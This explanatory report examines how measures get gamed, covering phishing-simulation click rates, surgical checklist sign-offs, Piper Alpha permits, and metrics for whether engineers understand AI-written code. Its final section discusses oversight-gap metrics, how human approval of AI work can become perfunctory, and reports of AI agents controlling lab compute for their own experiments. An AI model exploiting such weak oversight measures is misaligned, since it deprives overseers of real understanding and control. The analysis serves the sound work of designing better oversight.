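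A false sense of security might explain this. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the lesson, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is tentative.

In their 2024 study, Lain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of the reminder it provides. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some who entered their details saw a lesson. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The control group received no feedback.

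| After a mistake | People who made at least one | Share who fell for all three emails |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 151 | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 127 | 7.9% |

The warning worked about as well as the lesson, which suggests that people benefited from the reminder rather than the teaching. The percentages correspond to only one, two and ten people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Interviews with 25 employees support the same explanation. Most had skipped the lesson, and some who had fallen for all three emails could list the usual warning signs. They blamed the number of emails they had to process.

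The click rate is therefore a poor measure of knowledge, because people can know the rules and still miss a fake email when they are busy. It can also make people look more careless than they are. One interviewee was certain that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. Likewise, an engineer who understands an AI-built system could miss a planted fault late in a long day of reviews, so a test of reviewers would have to distinguish fatigue from ignorance.

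### How easier lures can reduce the click rate

At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about resetting their Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. This 29-point gap is many times larger than the 1.7-point benefit of the lessons. Only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for benefits, even though its subject was similar to holiday policy.

Suppose a company sends its staff 1,000 fake phishing emails in spring and another 1,000 in autumn, but fewer of the autumn emails are hard to spot. The staff are no better at spotting phishing by then, so their chance of clicking on each kind of email stays the same.

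| Lure | Chance of a click | Sent in spring | Clicks | Sent in autumn | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 600 | 180 | 100 | 30 |
| Medium | 10% | 150 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| Easy | 2% | 250 | 5 | 500 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

The click rate falls from 20% to 8%, and the company could report that its training had cut clicking by more than half. To correct for the change in lures, it should calculate the click rate separately for each level of difficulty and give the levels the same weights both times. With equal weights, the adjusted rate is

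(30% + 10% + 2%) ÷ 3 = 14% in both seasons.

The example is invented, but a similar fall could easily happen in practice. Among staff at UC San Diego Health who received no lessons, 20.4% clicked on an email about a traffic ticket and 9.0% on one about enrolling for benefits. An organisation that used the first email one year and the second the next would halve its click rate even if its staff had learned nothing.

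Comparing trained employees with an untrained control group is another way to correct for difficulty, because both groups receive the same email. For the benefits email, the four groups with lessons had click rates of 6.7% to 7.0%, so the lessons may have reduced clicking by about two percentage points. But organisations may have to train nearly everyone. Rozema and Davis could leave only a small group untrained because the company required most employees to receive annual training for compliance. The company trained the control group after the study.

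### Rating the difficulty of a lure

To use the first method, an organisation has to know how hard each lure is to spot. NIST created the Phish Scale to measure this. The scale combines two ratings (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023, *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*). The first rating is the number of cues that might reveal the email as fake, since an email with fewer cues is harder to spot. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, misleading web addresses, generic greetings and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts, so an email with three spelling errors and two grammatical ones has five cues.

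The second rating, "premise alignment", is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work and current events. An unexpected invoice is more convincing to someone in the accounts department than to a nurse. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* shows how an earlier version of the scale combined the ratings.

| | Story fits well | Fits moderately | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
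| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 19 fake emails. Two members of the company's security staff rated each one independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The scale put the three groups in the right order, but the small gap between easy and medium suggests it measures difficulty only roughly. A company that adjusts its click rate this way could still mistake a small change in difficulty for a change in how its staff respond.

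A security team that rates its own lures can distort the adjustment by labeling an easy email as hard. Phishing emails written by AI may contain few of the language errors that the scale counts, and Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful for them.

A company that plants faults in AI-written code to test its reviewers would need a similar adjustment. If reviewers found 60% of planted faults last year and 90% this year, the faults may have become more obvious. The company could check this by keeping some of last year's faults unpublished and giving them to reviewers who have not seen them.

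### The case for simulated phishing

Defenders of simulations can argue that these studies tested poor lessons rather than the whole idea. Proofpoint, which sells such training and whose platform UC San Diego Health used, replied to Ho and colleagues that research on learning made their results predictable. The study offers some support for better lessons. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one but didn't finish it. More conscientious people may have been more likely to finish, but that alone may not explain the difference, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't.

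Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found that the design of the lesson matters. They analysed 17 simulations that a university sent to 19,341 staff. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for everyone else. Most of this difference arose because some people are always more likely to click, but the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or that explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails, could largely remove this increase.

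In the same study, people who had clicked before were even more likely to click again when the next email used similar persuasive cues. Reusing a template may therefore lower the click rate among people who remember it and raise it among those who keep falling for the same trick.

Tóth and colleagues report the most favourable recent result. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner for a year and sent them over 13,000 fake emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded halved within six months. But the programme covered all employees, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The success rates of individual lures ranged from zero to 36%, so changes in which lures people received could account for some of the improvement. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021)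 lists several older, mostly smaller studies in which training also helped.

Regular simulations may be worthwhile as reminders even if nobody reads the lessons. Lain and colleagues suggest this could explain why their study, which sent three emails in six weeks, found a benefit while studies with longer gaps did not. If so, a low click rate shortly after a simulation would show that people were alert that month, and the organisation would have to keep reminding them.

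Defenders also point out that the click rate doesn't count people who report an attack. One quick report can let a security team remove an email from everyone's inbox. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and employees kept reporting throughout. Their reports also led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns. Rozema and Davis found that, of the 17 lures that people both clicked and reported, nine were reported before the first click, but training did not significantly improve this.

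Employees can also game a reporting rate by reporting every message, which would catch every fake email without any judgement. There is no evidence that this is common, but over-reporting already happens. In the 15-month study, 7,191 reports did not concern fake emails. Of these, 3,531 were about harmless messages and 2,371 about spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of the 7,191, and people had to decide only 689. A company could also track false reports, but penalising them might stop employees from reporting emails they were unsure about.

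## Surgical checklists and safety sign-offs

An operating team using the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist is supposed to pause three times and confirm aloud basics such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Many hospitals report completing it in almost every operation, but observers and video recordings show that teams often skip much of it, so they tick some items only as a formality. Several large studies have nevertheless found fewer deaths or complications after hospitals introduced the checklist. Other industries use similar sign-offs, and a public inquiry found that workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform had been careless with safety permits before the 1988 explosion.

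### What the team is meant to say

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the WHO checklist, which has 19 items in three stages. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their name, the operation and the part of the body. They also mention any allergies and confirm that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

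At "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the team confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete and that any specimen is correctly labelled.

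Surgical teams say checklist items aloud because each person knows something that the others may need. An anaesthetist who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can prepare for it. Ticking the box is a separate act, often done by a nurse, and doesn't pass on that information.

### From eight hospitals to national programmes

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate almost halved. The NHS began a national programme within weeks of the results.

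In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced. After June 2010, the province's hospitals always reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

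Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown a benefit. Haugen and colleagues showed one a year later, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). Surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in a random order, so the researchers could compare departments that were using it with those that had not yet started.

Two later studies used population-wide data. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist programme with the state's other hospitals. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) examined 6.8 million surgical admissions.

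| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Eight hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 Ontario hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norwegian trial, 2015 | Departments without and with the checklist | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
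| South Carolina, 2017 | 14 hospitals that completed the programme, 2010 and 2013 | 3.38% to 2.84% | Not compared |
| South Carolina, 2017 | The other 44 hospitals, 2010 and 2013 | 3.50% to 3.71% (not significant) | Not compared |
| Scotland, 2019 | Surgical patients, 2000 and 2014 | 0.76% to 0.46% | Not compared |

The rates differ so much partly because the studies included different patients and counted complications differently. Only the changes within each row are comparable.

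### Why Ontario's results were different

The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit. The estimated odds of death were 9% lower after the checklist, with a margin of error from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the small fall in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the study was large enough to contradict the 43% fall that a review had calculated from three earlier before-and-after studies.

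Ontario's patients also had less to gain from a checklist. About 61% went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery, so few were likely to die with or without one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital did not fall significantly either (from 1.71% to 1.58%).

Critics concentrated on how Ontario had introduced the checklist. In an editorial, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that hospitals were using it as often as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In an article published by Longwoods, a group that included people who had helped bring the checklist to Canadian hospitals objected to the study's method and feared that the study would harm patients. Other critics said that staff had not been properly trained. That is only partly fair, since 97 of the 101 hospitals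 told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or another special measure. But the province did not require teams to train together, and nobody checked how well they used the list.

The favourable studies are also open to doubt. The South Carolina hospitals volunteered, and those that finished the programme may have been better run, although their death rates had followed the same trend as other hospitals' before it began. Scotland introduced other safety measures at about the same time as the checklist. Deaths among its non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation.

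In the eight-hospital study, the researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which could explain much of the benefit. But at one hospital the share was 94% both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so the six steps cannot account for the drop there. The team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, might have helped, or staff might have taken more care because they were part of a study.

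Publication can also exaggerate success. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, nine had a significant change in complications, six for the better and three for the worse. Chance alone would produce about five such changes. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six that improved would have had a favorable result to publish.

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself can prevent complications. Ontario's experience suggests that a government cannot count on the same benefit by ordering hospitals to use the checklist and collecting their reports.

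A Dutch study offers a possible explanation, but Urbach and colleagues think much of the difference it found reflects how sick the patients already were. After one hospital made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams had completed it, and did not fall for other patients. A team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the paperwork, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably sicker from the start.

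### What observers saw

In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) compared records with practice at a children's hospital. The hospital recorded the checks before the first cut as complete in 100% of cases, but observers found that teams typically carried out four of the 13 items. Levy and colleagues blamed this on the way the hospital had introduced the list.

Later studies found similar gaps. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients' notes at an Australian hospital implied 100% compliance, while observers measured 3.5%. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) describes the same contrast between hospitals' own audits and direct observation in the United Kingdom, where the checklist is compulsory. Its researchers then watched 294 operations. Colorado hospitals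 had reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested they used it inconsistently. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues therefore collected 854 observations at ten of these hospitals and found that compliance fell short.

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of compliance. If an operation counts as compliant only when the team completes every item, one omission in each operation gives 0%. Counting individual items is more informative, and a Danish study did this with video.

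Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room with what a nurse had ticked in the electronic record. When reviewing the videos, they counted an item as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard, teams completed 47% of the items, while the records showed 89%.

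| Item | Operations where staff said it at the right stage | Operations where the record showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign in | 45 | 39 |
| Pulse oximeter working | 1 | 36 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0 | 43 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count | 15 | 42 |

Some of the extra ticks recorded real checks. Staff had checked the oximeter without saying so. They counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually more than ten minutes before closing the wound, so the count could have been out of date by the end. When they discussed the patient's position, it was at an earlier stage. Nobody can make an introduction silently, so about 40 of the ticks for introductions were false unless the staff had introduced themselves before the recording began.

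Staff also did some checks that were not recorded. They confirmed the patient's identity aloud in all 45 operations, but the nurse ticked the box in only 39. An auditor who relied on the record would have worried about this item, although it was one of the few that every team completed.

Self-ratings by staff only partly solve the problem. In a New Zealand study, *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018), operating-room staff could tell good use of the checklist from bad, but they rated themselves higher than outside observers did. Self-ratings could therefore help a hospital find its weaker teams without showing how good the best ones are.

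### How a check becomes a ritual

*Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist* reports that teams in a British trial got through the checklist faster with repetition and replaced whole questions with single words such as "antibiotics". One team knew the checklist well enough to recite it from memory. The researchers saw this as a sign of good coordination, but the team sometimes left items out, so they urged its members to go back to the paper copy.

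Time pressure has a similar effect. The median time out in the Danish recordings lasted about 42 seconds for eight items, or roughly five seconds each, which is long enough to confirm a name but not to discuss what might go wrong. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), Canadian surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses complained that the checklist delayed operations, and said it was harder to use in emergencies or when one patient quickly followed another.

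Most checks find nothing wrong. If one operation in 2,000 involves an error that the checklist would catch, a nurse who ticks every box without looking will be right in the other 1,999. At 400 operations a year, the nurse would encounter such an error about once every five years, so experience would give little reason to think that the check matters. An auditor who compared the ticks with the facts would find the record 99.95% accurate, although it was wrong in the one operation where a check could have helped.

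Staff rarely face consequences for falsely ticking an item, but they can for honestly leaving it blank. One surgeon told Gagliardi and colleagues that nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Others said there were no consequences for failing to use the list. Several of the 51 people interviewed had seen checklists marked as complete when they were not. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than most, but their accounts fit what observers saw elsewhere.

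The last factor is an outside demand for the record. Ontario published each hospital's compliance rate. *The ritualisation of the surgical safety checklist* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Canadian authorities also linked compliance to payments for surgery. Hospitals then had a reason to want complete records whether or not their teams had talked to each other. As with the NHS waiting-time targets, the people who could alter the figure also benefited from it.

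### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, developed a general theory of this problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Since the 1980s, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often lack the expertise or time to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling its own work, which consists largely of records. Organisations respond by producing records that an auditor can check. The audit then reassures the public, even if nobody has learned much about the quality of the work.

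Power describes two opposite ways an audit can go wrong. In "decoupling", staff satisfy the auditors with paperwork and carry on as before, so the audit has little effect. In "colonisation", the demands of the audit change the work, as when a nurse spends time on records that she would otherwise spend with the patient. Colonisation is close to the distortion that Campbell's law predicts.

Facey and colleagues studied how staff used the surgical checklist at a Canadian teaching hospital and identified two rituals, one improvised and one scripted. Together, the rituals reproduced the operating room's existing culture, and their connection to patient safety was unclear. This close observation of one hospital explains how a checklist can become a ceremony, but it doesn't measure how often that happens or whether it harms patients.

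Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers in Australia, define two terms in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). "Safety work" is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, risk assessments and signing permits. "The safety of work" is how well the organisation prevents harm while people do their jobs. Safety work can improve the safety of work, but it also has other purposes, such as showing regulators and customers that the organisation takes safety seriously. An activity that convinces them may continue for years without preventing an accident.

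In *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae examined what investigators of major accidents had written about earlier audits in their official reports. Investigators repeatedly concluded that auditors had missed serious problems or had looked at paperwork instead of conditions on site. In a companion paper, *Audit masquerade* (2024), the same researchers found that many corrections made after safety audits changed documents but left the physical hazards alone.

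Accident reports give a one-sided sample, because an audit that prevented an explosion leaves no accident to investigate. Investigators also know which valve failed, so a warning sign can seem more obvious to them than it would have to an auditor looking at hundreds of valves. The research therefore shows how audits fail but not how often. *Audit masquerade* is less vulnerable to this objection because it covers audits that were not chosen for having preceded a disaster.

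### Permits to work on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental. An explosion and fires on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the official inquiry and published his report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, in 1990.

The platform used a "permit to work" system. Before maintenance began, the person doing the job and the operator responsible for the equipment signed a form describing the work and the precautions. When the work stopped, they signed again, and the operator was supposed to know the equipment's condition. The signatures were meant to keep anyone from starting a machine that someone else had taken apart.

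On the day of the disaster, maintenance workers removed a safety valve connected to one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that night, the operators tried to start the first one, apparently unaware that the valve was missing. Cullen concluded that gas had most likely escaped around the plate and exploded. He reconstructed these events largely from witness accounts because the physical evidence lay on the seabed.

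The inquiry found that staff regularly departed from the written permit procedure. Workers left permits on a desk in the control room at the end of a shift instead of handing them over in person, and operators signed them without first checking that anyone had inspected the equipment. A completed form might therefore look the same whether or not two people had discussed the job. Staff also did not cross-reference permits for related jobs, and they kept suspended permits away from the control room, so the night shift could have missed even a carefully signed one.

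An accident that killed a worker on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers between shifts. Occidental's managers nevertheless believed the system was working, mainly because nobody reported otherwise. Government inspectors visited in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and missed faults that Cullen thought they could easily have found. He judged their inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

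Cullen wanted to improve permits, not abolish them. He also wanted training for the people who used them and a way of locking equipment so that nobody could start it by mistake. A physical lock prevents this even if the next shift has not read the form.

### The case for routine sign-offs

Even a hurried sign-off can do some good. It names the person responsible, which may make that person look more carefully and helps investigators afterwards. It also reminds people to do things they already intend to do. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Some of the Canadian staff who complained about their checklist also said it had reduced mislabelled specimens. The Danish teams that skipped more than half of the items still confirmed every patient's identity and operation before the first cut.

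Hospitals can also reverse ritual use of the checklist. The Australian hospital where observers had measured 3.5% compliance raised it to 63% by coaching staff, changing the process in response to their comments and replacing the paper form with a reusable laminated one. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised compliance from 30% to 96% in two years. The hospital had previously expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never told them. In a smaller study, Jain and colleagues made named team members responsible for particular items and provided a memory aid, and completion rose from under a third of items to 77%. These studies measured whether teams used the checklist, not whether fewer patients came to harm.

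How teams behave during the pauses may matter more than how many boxes they tick. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) on the South Carolina programme found that teams completed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the operations observed. Staff who said their teams always stopped at all three points were more likely to say the checklist had averted complications. This shows only what staff believed, and enthusiasts may have been more inclined to notice successes. Still, deaths fell in the hospitals that completed the programme, so a checklist can help even when teams use it imperfectly.

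Recent reviews mostly favour checklists. *Transforming surgical care and safety* argues that regular use can save lives in low- and middle-income countries, where unsafe procedures are nearly three times as common as in rich ones. The eight-hospital study supports this. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at its lower-income sites, while the smaller fall at the richer sites was not statistically significant. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* traces the idea to aviation and credits checklists there with dramatic reductions in catastrophic failures. Aircraft design and other procedures also improved, so checklists don't account for all of those reductions. Both papers are narrative reviews, which allow more freedom than systematic reviews in choosing studies. The orthopaedic review selected articles partly by how often other researchers had cited them, which could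 favour famous successes.

### Telling a working check from an empty one

Completion rates cannot settle the dispute, because defenders and critics both expect them to be high. A better test would be to plant errors in simulated operations, such as a consent form that names the left knee when the scan shows a problem in the right. If teams without a checklist notice the mismatch in 60% of simulations and teams that use one in their usual hurried way notice it in 61%, the routine adds almost nothing. If the teams with a checklist notice it in 85%, that would support the defenders, even if those teams sounded bored.

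Hospitals could also count the errors that the checklist catches in real operations. If one operation in 2,000 has an error that the checklist can catch, a hospital should find about five in 10,000 operations. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is less than 1%. A hospital with 10,000 completed checklists and no catches should therefore suspect that its teams are not really checking. But the true error rate is hard to know, and staff may correct a mistake without reporting it.

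Neither method separates the effect of the conversation from that of the written sign-off. To do so, a hospital could keep the spoken checklist everywhere but stop requiring the written sign-off in half of its operating rooms, chosen at random. Observers would compare how thoroughly the two groups carried out the checks. If teams without the sign-off skipped more items, that would show that the sign-off had helped keep the checks thorough. The same experiment would suit an engineer's approval of AI-written code, where the sign-off is often the only recorded part of the check.

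## Checks on whether engineers understand AI-written code

Besides the final sign-off on a code review, software companies can record how long engineers spend reviewing, who makes the important decisions and how many faults get past review. They can also quiz engineers. The Anthropic trial that Osmani described used a quiz to compare programmers who learned with and without AI. Such a quiz can easily fail. In one of the trial's pilot studies, 35% of the people barred from using AI used it anyway.

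### Review time, decisions and defects

Chan and colleagues say that oversight requires both understanding and control, so an engineer who understands a system but never checks it is not overseeing it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. None of the 14 metrics they propose tests what a person understands, but several record behaviour that a company might use to infer it.

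One metric is how researchers divide their time. Software would monitor their screens and sort their activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments and reviewing AI output. This could show when people have too little time to read what they approve. Suppose a team's AI-written changes rise from 20 to 60 a week while its reviewing time rises from 10 hours to 12. The time per change falls from 30 minutes to 12, but a company that tracked only total reviewing hours would see an improvement.

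Chan and colleagues warn that time is an imperfect guide to quality, and that the software can't measure mental effort or thinking done away from the computer. If pay depended on reviewing hours, even honest engineers would have a reason to work slowly, because someone who found a serious fault in five minutes would earn less than someone who read for an hour and missed it.

Chan and colleagues also propose a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Staff would report whether an AI system had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how people oversaw it. If staff adopt nearly every recommendation unchanged, the recommendations may be good, or staff may no longer understand the choices well enough to disagree.

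The answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues expect that some researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. If a regulator wanted people to change a certain share of the recommendations, staff could reword each one or move a launch date by a day to meet the target. They could also classify a decision as not high-stakes, much as police officers recorded thefts as lost property.

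A list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval has a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that exceptions might be easy to get and that human approval "could be perfunctory". Scientists have called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

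Measuring defects comes closer to what matters. For a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, a company would record whether a person had reviewed each item, how much AI had helped with the review, and when anyone found a defect. If more defects escaped review, either the AI system was making more mistakes or people were catching fewer of them. The company would have to hold the level of review constant to tell which.

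The defect rate counts only the defects that someone finds. Suppose engineers approve 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a defect. If later testing finds 30 of them, the recorded rate is 3%. If the company tests less and finds only 15, the rate falls to 1.5%, although the code is no better and the engineers understand no more. A team under pressure could also lower the rate by labelling defects as feature requests. Chan and colleagues add that existing tests may catch human mistakes better than AI ones, and that companies may count anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit as a review.

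Comparing reviewed with unreviewed code can mislead too. Engineers are likely to check the riskiest changes most carefully, so closely reviewed code could contain more defects than unreviewed code. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which ordinary changes receive a thorough review.

Chan and colleagues consider surveys, time tracking and permission lists the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, and expect defect tracking to take the most effort. But the measures that take the least effort to collect are also the easiest to distort. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention.

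### What Google's 88% counts

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research, but humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI could still have written most of the code, since a person can steer a change without writing any of it.

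The figure measures involvement, and a person can be involved without understanding much. An engineer who spends a day redesigning an AI system's solution has steered the change, but an engineer who types a single sentence asking for it may have steered it too. If Google set a target of 95%, teams could meet it by having a person click to start each task.

A percentage of changes also doesn't account for their size. Suppose that 88 of 100 changes involve a person and contain 50 lines each, while the other 12 contain 1,000 lines each. People were then involved in only 4,400 of the 16,400 lines, or 27%. The unsupervised changes could just as easily be small and routine.

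Some of the work AI agents do may not appear as code changes. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, said AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and use it to run their own experiments for the next model. The company has not disclosed the size of that share. An agent could run many experiments without changing much code, so someone would have to check separately whether people understand why it chose those experiments.

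### A trial with a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial that Osmani cited, which tested understanding directly. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran.

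Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half the participants a chat-based AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution to both tasks. All participants could search the web, had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven concepts and tested whether people could find errors, read code and explain how the library works. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because people can easily correct syntax mistakes with a web search or an AI query.

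The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher on average. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 100 trials.

The AI assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. A manager who looked only at the finished work would have ranked the AI group higher.

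The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But they have a plausible explanation for it. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, and people could not fix them without learning how the library worked. People who supervise AI-written code need the same debugging skill when the code fails.

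Participants had some idea of how much they had learned. Those without AI reported learning more, and some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Asking engineers how well they understand a change takes little effort, and their answers can be informative in a study where those answers have no consequences for them. They would probably be less candid if rating their own understanding as low delayed their work.

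The trial lasted about an hour and covered one library that participants did not need to learn for their jobs. It did not test whether experienced engineers lose their understanding of code they already know. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Participants had to type questions to it, whereas current coding agents can write and test whole changes by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to harm learning more because using them takes even less thought, but they did not test this.

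### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
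| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups cover 24 of the 26 people. Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% and the 12 in the last three about 69%. Osmani gives the average without AI as 67%, so the 12 people in the last three rows did about as well, on average, as people who had no assistant.

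The groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts might have scored higher because they were better programmers or more curious, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores.

Shen and Tamkin's study shows why time would be a poor comprehension metric. The slowest group had the lowest quiz scores, because its members spent their time sending code back to the assistant instead of working out what was wrong. Retyping the assistant's code by hand also took time without adding much understanding, as there was no notable difference in scores between people who retyped the code and people who pasted it.

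The people who scored 39% and those who scored 86% all had the assistant write the code, but only the second group asked questions afterwards, so no one could tell the groups apart from their finished code. A company might be tempted to count such questions in its chat logs, but engineers rewarded for asking could type "explain this" after every change and ignore the reply.

### Cheating in the pilot studies

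Before the main trial, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the group barred from using AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second, which had 107 people, but about 25% still broke the rule. People used AI both to write code and to answer the quiz. The researchers could tell because the coding platform recorded when someone copied the instructions or pasted code.

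Participants in the main trial were paid $150 whatever their score. If the pilots paid people the same way, nobody had anything to gain from scoring higher. Using AI would still have saved them effort, and employees at a company would have that same motive even if the quiz didn't affect their careers.

Undetected cheating on this scale could ruin a measurement. Suppose people would average 50% on a quiz without AI, but a quarter of them use it and get everything right. The quiz average would then overstate how well the group understands the material.

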